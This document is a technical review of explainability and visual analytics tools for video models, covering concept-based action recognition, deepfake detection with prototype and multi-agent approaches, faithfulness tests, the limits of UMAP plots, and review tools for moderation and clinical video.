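*Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of this kind called MoTIF. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, creates the list of concepts by proposing objects and actions based on sample training videos and their correct labels. MoTIF then splits each new video into short windows and measures how well every concept fits each window. It can adjust a concept's value in one window using its values in other windows, but keeps different concepts separate at this step so that their contributions remain traceable.

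MoTIF combines the windows' scores with a formula that gives the highest scores the most influence. If three windows score 1, 3 and 1 for a class, and the formula's temperature is 1, the combined score is log(e¹ + e³ + e¹) ≈ 3.24, and the middle window has a weight of e³ / (e¹ + e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.79. A simple average would be 1.67, so a short event is more likely to remain detectable in MoTIF's result. The weights also show the viewer which windows most influenced the score.

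The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of a large version of MoTIF with that of a model that averages the same kind of concepts over the whole video, and with that of two video networks that offer no concept explanations. The developers present the last two columns as context, not as a strict comparison.

| Videos | MoTIF | Averaged concepts | TSM | VideoMAE V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast (cooking) | 87.5 | 75.8 | 59.1 | not given |
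| HMDB51 (actions) | 83.0 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 88.1 |
| UCF101 (actions) | 98.0 | 97.5 | 95.9 | 99.6 |
| Something-Something V2 | 40.4 | 33.6 | 61.7 | 76.8 |

Keeping track of time helped most with the cooking videos. MoTIF did badly on Something-Something V2, whose classes describe relations such as "putting something onto something". Many of these actions look similar until one follows the movement, but some versions of MoTIF represent each window by a single frame. Knab and colleagues also warn that a peak in the model's attention over time is not evidence by itself. The peak shows which other windows the model used to update a concept, but the viewer still needs to check whether the concept was present and how much it contributed.

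Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraCE* that a heatmap over a footballer and a ball doesn't show whether a model used the swing of the leg, the path of the ball or the static scene. Their system, also called TraCE, uses optical flow to follow points through a video, usually for 16 frames, and keeps the 5% of foreground paths with the most movement. It groups similar paths from the training videos, and each group becomes a movement concept. These concepts have no names, so the interface draws a typical path over the video. A vision-language model supplies names for objects and scenes.

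For action recognition, TraCE multiplies the strength of each concept by a weight and adds up the results. Its accuracy averaged 90.8% on four datasets, compared with 91.8% for a classifier that used the same video encoder without concepts. On 32 actions from Something-Something V2, many of which differ only in direction, it scored 84.9% against 86.6%. This test is much easier than MoTIF's, which had 174 classes. On multiple-choice questions about videos, TraCE averaged 74.4% against 74.0%, a difference that Lee and colleagues do not consider significant.

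Fifty adults recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, judged the explanations. In each of 18 questions, they saw a video with two explanations and chose the one that better helped them understand why the model had predicted the action. Each explanation showed the three concepts that contributed most to the prediction. At least 93% of responses favoured TraCE over explanations based on body poses, and at least 93% favoured it over explanations based on verbal descriptions of movement. About 78% favoured it over a system that combined heatmaps with concept labels.

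In another 37 questions, participants rated how well a concept matched the movement in four clips that had activated it strongly. TraCE's movement concepts averaged 4.22 out of 5, compared with 2.52 for poses and 2.27 for verbal descriptions. When the researchers showed a random concept instead, TraCE's average fell to 2.67, which suggests that participants were responding to the match and not just to an attractive display.

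A separate study with 50 participants compared explanations for answers to questions about videos. Participants preferred TraCE to verbal descriptions in 70.4% of comparisons and to poses in 85.6%. To keep wrong answers from influencing preferences, Lee and colleagues included only questions that both models had answered correctly, so participants had no wrong answers to catch. Neither study measured whether the explanations made people more accurate, and neither recruited experts in the subject of the videos.

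### Written reasons from vision-language models

A vision-language model can describe a suspected flaw in ordinary words, such as a shadow that falls in the wrong direction. This description is much closer to an examiner's report than a heatmap is. In *Multi-Agent Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Deepfake Video Detection* (2026), Zou, Zhang and colleagues divide the work among five models. Four write observations about texture, lighting, motion and physical plausibility, without giving a verdict. The fifth, called the judge, reads their reports, looks at frames from the video if the designers allow it, and gives a verdict with a short explanation.

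The researchers tested the system on real videos and on fakes from 20 generators absent from the training data, including Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0. It classified 69.87% of the videos correctly. Its recall, the share of a class that it finds, was 81.82%. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of its positive verdicts that are correct, was 53.28%. If both figures refer to the same class, only about 40% of the videos that the system placed in that class belonged there. The system outperformed the other detectors and general-purpose models tested, but an examiner could not rely on its verdict alone.

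The judge's training is another reason to be cautious about its explanations. Zou and colleagues first had five other models examine each training video and give reasons for calling it real or fake. A text-only model then combined these reasons into one explanation. It was given the correct label and favoured the reasons from models that had got it right. If all five had been wrong, it reinterpreted their observations to fit the correct label. Some of the training explanations were therefore written to justify a label that had already been supplied, and a judge trained on them could learn to write convincing arguments that have little to do with its own decisions.

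The separate reports offer a way to check this. With the reports alone, the judge's F1 score was 51.01%, not far below the 53.28% it reached with both reports and frames. An examiner could remove the lighting report from the text-only version and see whether the verdict changed. If the judge cited a false shadow but gave the same verdict without the lighting report, the shadow is very unlikely to have been decisive.

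### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed. A *deletion test* measures the faithfulness of a relevance map by removing pixels, starting with those the map marks as most important, and recording how quickly the model's probability falls. An *insertion test* starts with the pixels removed and adds them back in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. The score for each test is the average probability over the whole process. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score, while a random pixel order would score about the same on both.

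The table shows some of Uchiyama and colleagues' results for one network. The overall score is insertion minus deletion, calculated from unrounded values. The last column shows how often the strongest point of the map fell on or near the person performing the action. SmoothGrad calculates how sensitive the network's score is to each pixel and averages the result over several noisy copies of the video.

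| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Overall | Peak on person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.206 | 0.632 | 0.426 | 65.1% |
| Ordinary occlusion | 0.160 | 0.585 | 0.424 | 52.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.299 | 67.6% |
| Adaptive occlusion | 0.158 | 0.646 | 0.489 | 68.2% |
| Adaptive occlusion, fast version | 0.193 | 0.621 | 0.428 | 76.3% |

SmoothGrad had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. It tends to mark small, scattered areas. Removing them quickly disrupts the model's calculation, but adding them back doesn't provide enough of the scene for the model to recognise the action. Reporting only one of the tests could therefore make the method look excellent or poor. Deletion also creates videos unlike anything in the training data, which may partly explain why the model's predicted probability falls.

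The fast version of adaptive occlusion pointed to the person more often than the full version but scored lower overall for faithfulness. A map that highlights what people expect can therefore be less faithful than one that doesn't. When experts say that an explanation looks right, they may be judging how well it agrees with their own view of the video.

The scores also depend on the model. On the TimeSformer network, ordinary occlusion had an overall score of only 0.003, so the order of importance in its maps was almost uninformative. Adaptive occlusion scored 0.069. So a developer can't assume that a mapping method that passes a test on one classifier will work on another.

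In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced another test, the *sanity check*, which replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned, however sensible it looks. When Uchiyama and colleagues randomised their network layer by layer, the adaptive maps broke down, so they passed the check. Passing shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but not that it marks the right areas.

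The equivalent of deletion for concepts is to switch some of them off. Lee and colleagues did this with videos of actions in a known direction, which TraCE classified with 81.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 56.9% when they switched off the movement concepts for the correct direction, but was 82.2% when they switched off the same number for the opposite direction. This is good evidence that the model used the direction concepts in the way their drawings suggest. The evidence was weaker for UCF101, where the effect of removing the highest-ranked movement concepts was less clearly different from that of removing random ones.

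### Why a faithful map may still not help

Suppose a PRP map correctly shows that a "manipulated" prototype matched the edge of a speaker's chin. Flicker where someone blended in a new face, compression traces, or a shadow could each produce the same bright area. The watermark on the horse pictures was easy to interpret because anyone can see that letters aren't part of a horse. But an examiner would expect to find signs of a face swap at the chin, so the map may seem to confirm the manipulation without identifying any flaw.

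When a detector wrongly classifies a genuine video as manipulated, a faithful map marks the pixels that caused the error and looks no different from a map of a real forgery. An examiner who assumes the marked area was altered will repeat the error. It is safer to replay those frames at full resolution and look for a defect that doesn't depend on the detector.

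## How are prototypes, embeddings and relevance maps linked on the screen?

On ProtoExplorer's analysis screen, an examiner who selects a stretch of video sees which prototypes contributed to its score and can open each one to view its frames, movement and relevance map. On the refinement screen, the examiner compares the prototypes, partly using a map of embeddings, and can delete or replace them. De Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues based this division on a model of how people reason with interactive displays.

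### Two loops of reasoning

They adapted the model from *Knowledge Generation Model for Visual Analytics* (Sacha, Stoffel and colleagues, 2014). The model has a computer side (data, models and visualisations) and a human side (three loops). In the *exploration loop*, a person does something with the system, such as changing a display, and observes the result. An interesting observation is a *finding*. In the *verification loop*, the person looks for findings that support or contradict a hypothesis. A finding becomes an *insight* when the person can interpret it in terms of the subject. In the *knowledge generation loop*, the person comes to trust the insights enough to treat them as knowledge, and forms new hypotheses from them.

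For an examiner, a rise in the "manipulated" score 31 seconds into a video is a finding. It becomes an insight if the examiner replays those frames and recognises the flickering edge that a face swap can leave. Sacha and colleagues advise treating an insight based on weak evidence as a new hypothesis, so the examiner would still have to rule out other causes, such as compression. The absence of an expected pattern is also a finding. If the examiner sees a flaw in the mouth but the score stays flat, the detector may have missed it.

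ProtoExplorer's process model has two linked loops, one about the video and one about the classifier. In the first, the examiner might hypothesize that someone altered the speaker's mouth between the 31st and 33rd seconds. In the second, the examiner might hypothesize that a certain prototype responds to compression rather than manipulation. A prototype with no visible flaw, like the nose in the earlier example, can lead the examiner from the first loop to the second.

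Sacha and colleagues also distinguish between actions that change a view and actions that build a model. Selecting two seconds on a timeline only changes the view, but deleting a prototype changes the classifier, so a laboratory needs to record any refinements made before an analysis.

### One review on the analysis screen

For example, an examiner assessing a one-minute interview chooses the video and sees two scores for each frame, one for "pristine" and one for "manipulated". The examiner can then look for places where the "manipulated" score rises above the "pristine" one.

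A rise in the score only approximately marks where an alteration begins, because DPNet takes the picture of the face from the first frame of a ten-frame clip and the movement from all ten. If an alteration begins at frame 775, a clip that starts at frame 766 already includes some of the altered movement, so the score could rise nine frames, or 0.36 seconds, early. An examiner who has to tell a court which frames are suspicious should step through the footage around the rise rather than copy its start from the timeline.

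The examiner then narrows the time range, which filters the prototypes as well as the scores. This can change which prototype ranks first. For example, a flickering-chin prototype might contribute 0.9 points per clip during two suspicious seconds and 0.1 during the other 58, while a smeared-teeth prototype contributes 0.2 throughout. Averaged over the whole minute, the chin contributes only about 0.13, so the teeth rank first. Within the two seconds, the chin ranks first. If the software ranked prototypes only for the full video, the examiner would start with the wrong one.

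ProtoExplorer shows a prototype in four forms, because a single picture cannot convey an excerpt that includes movement:

- The animation plays the excerpt, so the examiner can see a flicker or a wobble as it would appear in the video.
- The still frames let the examiner look for blurred edges or missing details that pass too quickly in the animation.
- The flow fields show the movement that the detector received as input. If the head is still but the arrows along the jaw keep changing direction, the edge of the face is moving separately from the rest.
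- The relevance map marks the pixels that contributed to the match.

The examiner can use the relevance map and the prototype animation to describe the suspected flaw and look for it in the disputed interview footage. If the chin is bright on the relevance map, that is where to look. If the prototype animation shows a flicker and the interview shows the same flicker there, the examiner has an observation that another person can check by watching the video. If the interview shows a steady chin with a shadow across it, the detector may have matched the shadow.

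### The refinement screen

The second screen addresses two weaknesses that de Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues identify in prototype-based deepfake detectors. Prototypes tend to be too similar to each other, and some are much easier to interpret than others. The expert can delete or replace a prototype, aiming to make the predictions easier to interpret and less biased without losing accuracy. The screen's displays help with different parts of that decision.

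| Display | Question for the expert |
|---|---|
| Prototypes sorted by weight | Which prototypes can affect the score most? |
| Nearby candidates | What could replace this prototype? |
| Map of embeddings | Which other examples does the model treat as similar? |
| Radar plot | How do the examples compare on several measures at once? |
| Landmark density plot | Which parts of the face do the examples come from? |
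| Confusion matrix | Which kinds of error does the model make? |
| ROC curve | How do those errors change with the threshold? |

A prototype's weight is a sensible place to begin, but how much the prototype matters in practice also depends on its similarity to the clips. A prototype with a weight of 1.2 and a similarity of 0.3 to a clip contributes 0.36 points, while one with a weight of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.72. An expert who works down the list by weight may therefore spend time on a prototype that is rarely similar to any clip.

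Nearby candidates are training excerpts whose embeddings lie close to that of the prototype. Replacing a prototype with a nearby candidate should disturb the classifier less than replacing it with a distant one, because patches that matched the old prototype will still be close to the new one. But a nearby candidate may also share the original's flaw. If the model was responding to compression, for example, the nearest candidates may well be compressed in the same way.

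A radar plot places several measurements on spokes around a common centre and joins them into a shape, so users can compare examples at a glance. A density plot of facial landmarks, which are reference points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, can show that a set of prototypes is concentrated around the nose and covers too little of the hairline. This matters to examiners who have to show that they considered the whole face.

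The *confusion matrix* counts correct and incorrect decisions for each class. For example, in a test set of 100 manipulated and 100 pristine videos, a detector might find 90 of the manipulated videos and wrongly flag 5 pristine ones before an edit. After the edit and refitting, it might find 88 and wrongly flag 3. Accuracy is 92.5% both times, but the detector now misses two more manipulated videos and wrongly flags two fewer pristine ones. A forensic laboratory might prefer the second result, while a platform searching for fakes might prefer the first.

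The *ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve* plots the share of fakes found against the share of genuine videos wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The expert can use it to judge whether the edit improved the detector. If the old curve already passed through the point where 88% of fakes are found and 3% of genuine videos are wrongly flagged, raising the threshold would have had the same effect without changing any prototypes.

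Neither the matrix nor the overall accuracy reveals a bias unless the expert calculates them separately for each group. An edit could reduce errors on men's faces and increase them on women's by the same number, leaving both unchanged.

The designers added the embedding map, the radar plot and the landmark density plot after the first round of sessions with forensic experts. The map is the hardest of the three to read correctly because it looks like an ordinary scatterplot, but the distances between its points can't be interpreted in the same way.

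### How UMAP draws the map

ProtoExplorer uses UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) to turn each list of 256 numbers into a position on a flat map. As Coenen and Pearce explain in *Understanding UMAP*, the program first connects each point to its neighbours in the original space. It then arranges the points on the map so that their connections match the original ones as closely as possible.

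*UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, gives each connection a weight based on distance:

weight = exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

Here d is the distance from a point to one of its neighbours, ρ is the distance to its nearest neighbour, and σ is a scale the program chooses separately for each point. An appendix to the paper prints −d − ρ in the exponent, which must be a slip, since the nearest neighbour would then not get a weight of 1. For a point with three neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and a σ of 0.15, the weights are 1, 0.51 and 0.07. Points that are not among the chosen number of nearest neighbours get a weight of 0.

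The connection between two points may have a different weight in each direction, because each point has its own ρ and σ. The program combines the two weights, a and b, as a + b − ab, so weights of 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.6.

On the map, the strength of a connection depends only on the distance D between the two dots. With the software's default settings, the formula is approximately:

strength = 1 / (1 + 1.929 × D^1.583)

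Two dots at a distance of 1 have a strength of 0.34, and two at a distance of 10 have 0.013. The program starts with a rough layout and moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch between these strengths and the original weights, measured with a form of cross-entropy. Strongly connected dots move together and unconnected dots move apart.

The user can change the result through two main settings. The number of neighbours controls the level of detail, with low values bringing out fine detail and high values the overall shape. The minimum distance between dots controls how tightly they pack together.

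### What distances and gaps on the map do not show

Because σ adapts to each point's surroundings, the map loses information about how varied a group is. If the three neighbours in the example were ten times as far away, at 2, 3 and 6, σ would also be ten times as large and the weights would again be 1, 0.51 and 0.07. A group of almost identical patches can therefore take up as much room as a group of quite different ones. Coenen and Pearce call the relative sizes of clusters essentially meaningless. This makes it harder for an expert to find redundant prototypes, since prototypes that look well spread on the map may be nearly the same.

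Another reason distances between clusters are unreliable is that all non-neighbours have a weight of 0, however different they are. Moving two unconnected dots from a distance of 10 to 20 reduces the mismatch by only about 0.009, while moving two fully connected dots from a distance of 1 to 2 increases it by about 0.84. The final layout therefore depends much more on keeping neighbours together than on placing separate clusters at the right distance.

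*ClusterGraph* (2024) shows how a UMAP plot can misrepresent distances, using protein measurements from mice. It divided the plot into ten clusters and compared their positions with the distances in the original ten-dimensional data. One cluster in the top left corner looked like an outlier but wasn't one in the data. Another near the centre was much farther from the rest than it appeared.

Sources differ on how well UMAP preserves the overall arrangement of the data. Coenen and Pearce found that it tends to preserve more than t-SNE, an older method that also focuses on neighbours. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, note that researchers often cite the original UMAP paper for this advantage, although later tests do not always support it. Both sources advise against using the distance between two clusters to judge how different they are.

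Gaps between clusters can also mislead. In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) scattered 2,000 points at random on a flat surface in three-dimensional space. A t-SNE plot of these points showed clusters separated by empty areas, though the data had no such structure. The plot scored almost as well as a perfect one on two common quality measures, because most points still had the right neighbours. The experiment did not use UMAP, but Coenen and Pearce report that UMAP can also produce false clusters from random noise, especially when the number of neighbours is set low.

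Ros and colleagues propose the Gap Index to detect such distortion. The program divides the plot into triangles with dots at their corners, then compares each triangle's share of the total area with the share taken by the same three points in the original data. If a triangle covers 6% of the plot but only 2% of the original total, its distortion is (0.06 − 0.02) / 0.06, or about 0.67. A positive value means the plot has stretched the space, and a negative value means it has compressed it. An interface could colour the background by this value to show viewers which gaps to doubt.

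The index might work less well for embeddings with as many dimensions as ProtoExplorer's. Ros and colleagues warn that when the data have many dimensions, the original triangles can all have similar areas, so the index mostly reflects how densely the dots lie on the plot. They suggest trying a different distance measure in such cases.

Jeon and colleagues reviewed earlier tests and concluded that UMAP suits finding a point's neighbours, spotting outliers and identifying clusters. It is unsuitable for judging distances, comparing densities or assessing how well two classes are separated. UMAP tends to exaggerate the distance between classes, so an expert who sees manipulated and pristine examples in separate clusters may overestimate how well a deepfake detector tells them apart. The confusion matrix and the ROC curve are better evidence of this.

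Even the designers of visual analytics tools often make these mistakes. Jeon and colleagues examined 136 papers that used such plots for visual analysis. UMAP appeared in 31 of them and had the highest rate of misuse among the four most common methods. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that analysts commonly interpreted distances between clusters on plots that do not preserve them. The forensic experts who found ProtoExplorer's map difficult to understand were therefore having trouble with a kind of plot that specialists also misuse.

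The map is most useful for suggesting candidate prototypes. An expert can pick a dot near a poor prototype, play its excerpt, and check the actual distance between the two embeddings before replacing the prototype. The expert can also rerun UMAP with other settings. The method is partly random, so a cluster that disappears on the second run deserves little trust.

### What linking adds

The examiner can use one display to follow up on what another shows. After seeing a rise on the timeline, the examiner opens the prototypes for that time range to find which part of the face is involved. The relevance map marks the chin, and the examiner plays the animation to see what is wrong there. If the animation shows nothing unusual, the examiner can look for a clearer candidate on the refinement screen, then use the confusion matrix to see how the replacement changes the model's errors.

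Because these displays are linked, the examiner doesn't have to copy frame and prototype numbers between separate programs, and so can't compare a relevance map with the wrong half-second of video by miscopying a number. The examiner can also quickly test a doubt, such as whether the same prototype still comes first when the time range is half a second shorter.

This benefit is inferred from the design. De Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues did not compare ProtoExplorer with a version that had the same displays without the links. Their sessions cannot show whether experts gained from the links, from the individual displays, or from having prototypes to look at. A comparison of the two versions would have to measure how quickly and accurately examiners located alterations in videos of known origin.

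Linking can also carry an error in a UMAP plot into the connected displays, as Jeon and colleagues warn. An expert who chooses a replacement prototype from a cluster that exists only in the UMAP plot will see a real excerpt, a real relevance map and a real change in the confusion matrix, but none of these will show that the cluster is false. Agreement between the displays is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the scores, prototypes, embeddings and relevance maps all come from the same classifier. If DPNet has learned to recognise compression, then compression will raise the score on the timeline, match a prototype and be highlighted on the relevance map.

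## What design principles recur in tools for other kinds of video?

Tools for reviewing shopping livestreams, kitchen recordings and patients' movements share many design choices with ProtoExplorer, although different teams built them for different jobs. If the teams ran tests at all, they usually tested the whole tool rather than individual features. A recurring choice seemed sensible to several teams, but that is weaker evidence than a test showing that it improves people's judgement.

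### Show the whole recording before the details

Livestream moderators tend to watch a video from beginning to end so as not to miss a violation. VideoModerator, the tool that Tang and colleagues built for them, starts with an overview in three linked views:

- The video view has a player and a timeline divided into segments. The colour of a segment shows which of the platform's four policies it may violate.
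- The frame view places sampled frames from left to right by time and from top to bottom by visual similarity, and groups them into shots and scenes. A circular chart around a picture from each scene shows the risks that the models detected there.
- The audio view turns speech into text, counts the words that appear on a list of risky terms, and shows when the streamers said them.

The designers considered two other timelines. One marked risky moments with triangles, but gave so little context that moderators might skip violations elsewhere. The other showed risk as a continuous band, which contained too much information for the worst moments to stand out.

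In one example, a moderator opens a video of two streamers selling orange juice. The timeline shows risks in the middle and the second half. The moderator starts with the riskiest of the four scenes in the frame view. It contains a QR code that links to a competing shopping platform, which is enough to reject the video. The moderator keeps looking and, in the second scene, finds a picture of a turtle, which the chart identifies as a protected species. Another passage shows no risk in the frame view, but the audio view shows that the streamers are claiming their juice can cure any disease. The moderator then picks the most obvious category of violation and submits the decision.

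Tang and colleagues tested the coloured timeline first, by adding it to an e-commerce company's existing review tool. For five days, 80 professional moderators did their normal work with it. Compared with the company's historical figures, they reviewed 22.1% more videos in the same time, and the share of violating videos they missed fell by 81%. But no group used the old tool during the same week, so part of the improvement may have come from easier videos or from moderators taking more care because they knew about the trial.

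A laboratory study compared the full VideoModerator interface with a basic review tool that had a player and a wall of frames. Twelve volunteers judged 18 videos in all, using each tool on different videos. With VideoModerator, they took an average of 32.5 seconds per video and chose the correct label 72% of the time, compared with 39.6 seconds and 62% with the basic tool. Only two of the volunteers had done moderation work, so the study is weak evidence of how much experienced moderators would gain.

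The volunteers used the timeline less than the pilot might suggest. Eight of them began with the frame view, and most returned to the timeline only to confirm that a video was normal. Tang and colleagues infer that people prefer to see a model's results attached to the pictures.

Film scholars can use a similar overview to study where one shot ends and the next begins. *PERSIST* (2026) describes a browser tool in which dragging a marker along a timeline updates a filmstrip, a chart of the model's signals and an inspector for the current frame. Another view shows the model's internal state as a path that stays in one place during a shot and jumps at a cut. The scholar can see whether the model treated a sudden change, such as a flash, as a cut.

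Collections of photographs have no time axis, so their overview needs a different order. *ASAP* (Huang, Ueno and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding patterns in AI-generated images that fool a detector. Its overview is a grid, 30 by 30 cells by default, that places images with similar embeddings close together. A small chart in each cell shows how many real and fake images the detector classified correctly. In one example, an analyst compares two neighbouring cells of horse heads. The detector misses many more fakes in one than in the other, and the analyst traces the difference to the area around the horses' eyes.

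The detector determines which pictures are neighbours in this grid, so another detector could put the same two pictures far apart. A timeline shows frames in the order they were recorded, so a reviewer can compare the moments before and after a suspicious event whichever model is in use. ASAP's charts also require images already labelled as real or fake, so they can't be used on a single disputed picture.

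Ten people tested ASAP, eight of them computer science graduate students. They took an average of 8 minutes to identify patterns in fake horses and faces, and 18 minutes to analyse one pattern in depth. All completed both tasks, but Huang and colleagues did not compare ASAP with another tool.

### Keep the footage beside every explanation

*Track Xplorer* (Cavallo and Demiralp, 2018) describes a case in which the original footage exposed errors by both the classifiers and the people who labelled the data. The classifiers were meant to detect movements in people with Parkinson's disease. They used data from six motion sensors on the wrists, feet, chest and back, and the video served only as a check. The 25 patients performed a fixed set of tasks in sessions of about an hour.

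Track Xplorer stacks horizontal tracks on a shared timeline next to a synchronised video player. By default, blue blocks show when a classifier detected a movement and green blocks show when a human annotator did. The analyst can combine tracks with simple commands. Suppose the classifier marks walking from 10 to 20 seconds and the annotator marks it from 12 to 22. Intersecting the tracks gives seconds 12 to 20, where the two agree. Subtracting the annotator's track from the classifier's leaves seconds 10 to 12, a possible false alarm. The reverse subtraction leaves seconds 20 to 22, which the classifier may have missed.

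The analyst can then play every passage in the resulting track, one after another. The project team did this for a walking classifier and found that it had mistaken getting up from a chair and buttoning a coat for walking, because it relied on the chest sensor. A step detector in the shoes had counted foot tremors as steps. The team decided to retrain the models with other sensors or with examples of the movements the models had misclassified.

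Some apparent false alarms were the annotators' errors. In several passages, the patient had walked out of the camera's view, so the annotator could not label the movement. Some walking labels began before the patient's feet moved, probably because the annotator knew which task came next. A chart of the two tracks would have shown each disagreement, but the team needed the footage to explain it.

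Comparing times strictly can also make a useful classifier look poor. In one example with four events, the comparison shows seven stretches of apparent error because the predictions start or end at slightly different times than the labels. Track Xplorer has a command that ignores these differences, which reveals that the classifier found three of the four events. This would suit a clinician counting how often a patient stood up, but a forensic examiner who has to identify the altered frames would still need the strict comparison.

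A team of 14 data scientists, domain experts and managers used the tool for most of the project, including at weekly meetings. Cavallo and Demiralp report that it helped the team choose models, drop some sensors and ask for better labels. They did not run a controlled test or measure how much the classifiers improved, so the evidence consists of errors the team found and decisions it made.

Language models have made it possible to link footage to a written explanation. *UrbanClipAtlas* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about street videos. If the user clicks on a vehicle mentioned in the answer, the player jumps to the first frame where a detector found it and shows its path. Pointing at "crosswalk" highlights the crosswalk in the picture. The user can check the answer against the video, but the box around a vehicle is not independent confirmation, because the detector searches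 for a description taken from the answer.

### Let people move between one case and the dataset

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested *DETOXER*, a tool for finding errors in models that recognise activities, with kitchen videos in which several labels can apply at once, such as "cut", "potato" and "cutting board". With only ten labels, each frame has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. That is too many for anyone to check separately, so the screen shows results at three levels.

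| Level | Display | Question for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | A strip for each label, coloured by the model's confidence at each moment | When does the model detect the potato? |
| Video | The five most relevant labels and the video's error rates | Which video should I open? |
| Dataset | Overall accuracy, and error rates for each object | Which objects does the model get wrong most often? |

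The error rates separate *false positives*, where the model detects something that isn't there, from *false negatives*, where it misses something that is. Showing both helps because people reviewing a model's results tend to examine what it detected and can easily overlook what it missed.

A user might start at the dataset level with an object that the model often misses, then open a video that contains the object and has a high rate of false negatives. If the strips for "cut" and "cutting board" light up while the one for "potato" stays dark, the model has either missed the potato or wrongly detected the other two. The user can watch the footage to see which. If the same mismatch appears in other videos, the user has probably found a systematic error.

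Model developers used this approach on videos of laboratory procedures. The classifier's accuracy was about 84%, but it missed the salt bottle about 70% of the time. The strips showed that the bottle almost always went undetected when "get" and "pipette" were present. The developers queried the model and found a 0.98 probability that it would leave out the bottle in this combination. In the kitchen videos, they found that another model often detected pineapple falsely because it confused pineapple with cucumber.

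Nourani and colleagues also asked 15 computing students to spend 30 minutes looking for the model's errors while thinking aloud. Ten worked mainly from individual videos, two started from the dataset, and three switched between the two. Participants reported using the coloured strips significantly more often than the dataset panel, although most found both helpful. The study had no comparison tool, and its results describe how participants used the displays, not how many errors they found.

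### Use the expert's own categories

Clinicians assess a stroke patient's arm by watching how the patient reaches for, grasps, moves and releases an object. A classifier that divides the same video into arbitrary two-second clips gives them results they can't easily connect with this assessment. *Data Acquisition Through Participatory Design for Automated Rehabilitation Assessment* (2025) describes an interface that helped novices divide videos using a standard set of movement segments. Clinicians rated 700 of the resulting videos and reported problems with the divisions in 28, or 4%. In earlier work without the standard interface, they had reported problems in 10%. The two projects may have differed in other ways, so the interface might not account for the whole improvement.

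*Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* (Ahmed and Rikakis, 2026) describes a system, xAARA, whose output uses these categories. It scores exercises from a standard arm test on a scale from 0 to 3, scores four phases of the movement, and lists possible problems with the movement's quality. A clinician who sees a score of 2 can see whether the patient had trouble with the grasp or with putting the object down.

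The categories also affected training. Training the same model on more detailed assessments by two clinicians, instead of one clinician's ordinary scores, raised its accuracy from 78.6% to 87.4%. The detailed labels were also more consistent, which may explain part of the improvement.

A training platform for surgeons follows the same principle. *An Integrated Video-AI Platform for Action-Level Microanastomosis Training and Performance Feedback* (Meng and Donoho, 2026) divides videos of simulated operations on tiny blood vessels into six surgical actions and assesses performance on five aspects of an existing surgical rating scale. Meng and Donoho tested the platform on 72 procedures by 17 participants. The model identified the actions with 87.66% accuracy, or 93.62% after a further step that accounted for the usual order of an operation. These figures don't measure whether trainees learned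 faster.

Explanations in ordinary language can still be too vague for a specialist. In *BioGait-VLM* (2026), four specialists in spinal cord compression in the neck rated explanations of how patients walked, without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred explanations with specific measurements to phrases such as "walking difficulty". The 52 videos came from only six patients, and each specialist saw a different set of 13, so the study has no measure of agreement between them.

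Experts and classifiers can also apply the same label differently. In the Parkinson's project, the annotators counted movement as walking only if the patient took at least three steps in the same direction. The classifier counted any movement across the floor that involved the feet, including a couple of steps to reach an object. The team discovered the difference only by looking into the false alarms. An interface that displays an expert's terms should therefore include definitions, preferably with example footage.

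### Show uncertainty without hiding near misses

DETOXER's coloured strips show the model's probability for each label at every moment. This helped the developers see that their kitchen model had given probabilities between 0.2 and 0.6 to many of the bowls it missed, which suggested that better training data might help. If the interface had shown only "bowl" or "no bowl", these near misses would have looked the same as bowls with a probability near zero.

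Track Xplorer normally draws a prediction as a block only if its score passes a threshold, and uses a paler colour for less confident predictions. An analyst can also display the full curve of scores and move the threshold to see which events appear or disappear. The blocks are easier to compare with an annotator's labels, but the curve is better for finding events the classifier almost detected.

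A tool can also withhold a result. xAARA refers cases to a clinician when its confidence is low. Referral suits the arm test because two trained clinicians gave different scores for 124 of 904 exercises (13.7%). In all 124 cases, the model's score matched one of the two clinicians' scores.

xAARA's confidence may nevertheless be too high. On 788 exercises, 94.2% of its scores agreed with the clinicians' consensus, so 5.8% did not. Its average uncertainty was 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a score with four possible values, a system with such low uncertainty should be wrong at most about 2.3% of the time if its probabilities are accurate. If both figures describe the same predictions, the system was wrong more than twice as often as its confidence implied, and some doubtful cases may not reach a clinician.

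Four clinicians who had not helped develop xAARA each reviewed 100 of its assessments after an hour of training. They took about two and a half minutes per task, and all said they would be willing to adopt it. They agreed with every score of 0 and 1, and with at least 97.5% of the scores of 2. Ahmed and Rikakis would have tested this agreement more strictly by having the clinicians score the videos before seeing the system's scores.

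Designers disagree about whether to show uncertainty as a number. Tang and colleagues recommend pictures over exact scores, which makes sense for a moderator who has seconds to decide where to look. ASAP uses paler colours for less confident predictions but shows exact values when the user points at a chart. An expert who has to write a report will probably need the number and need to know how often the model is right when it gives that number.

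### Hide what the current task does not need

In the Parkinson's project, Track Xplorer had almost 100 tracks, too many to compare at once. The analyst can select a moment in the video and have the program move the relevant tracks to the top. If a patient is getting up from a chair at that moment, the tracks for sitting, standing and rising appear together. The other tracks remain available, so the analyst can still look there for an explanation.

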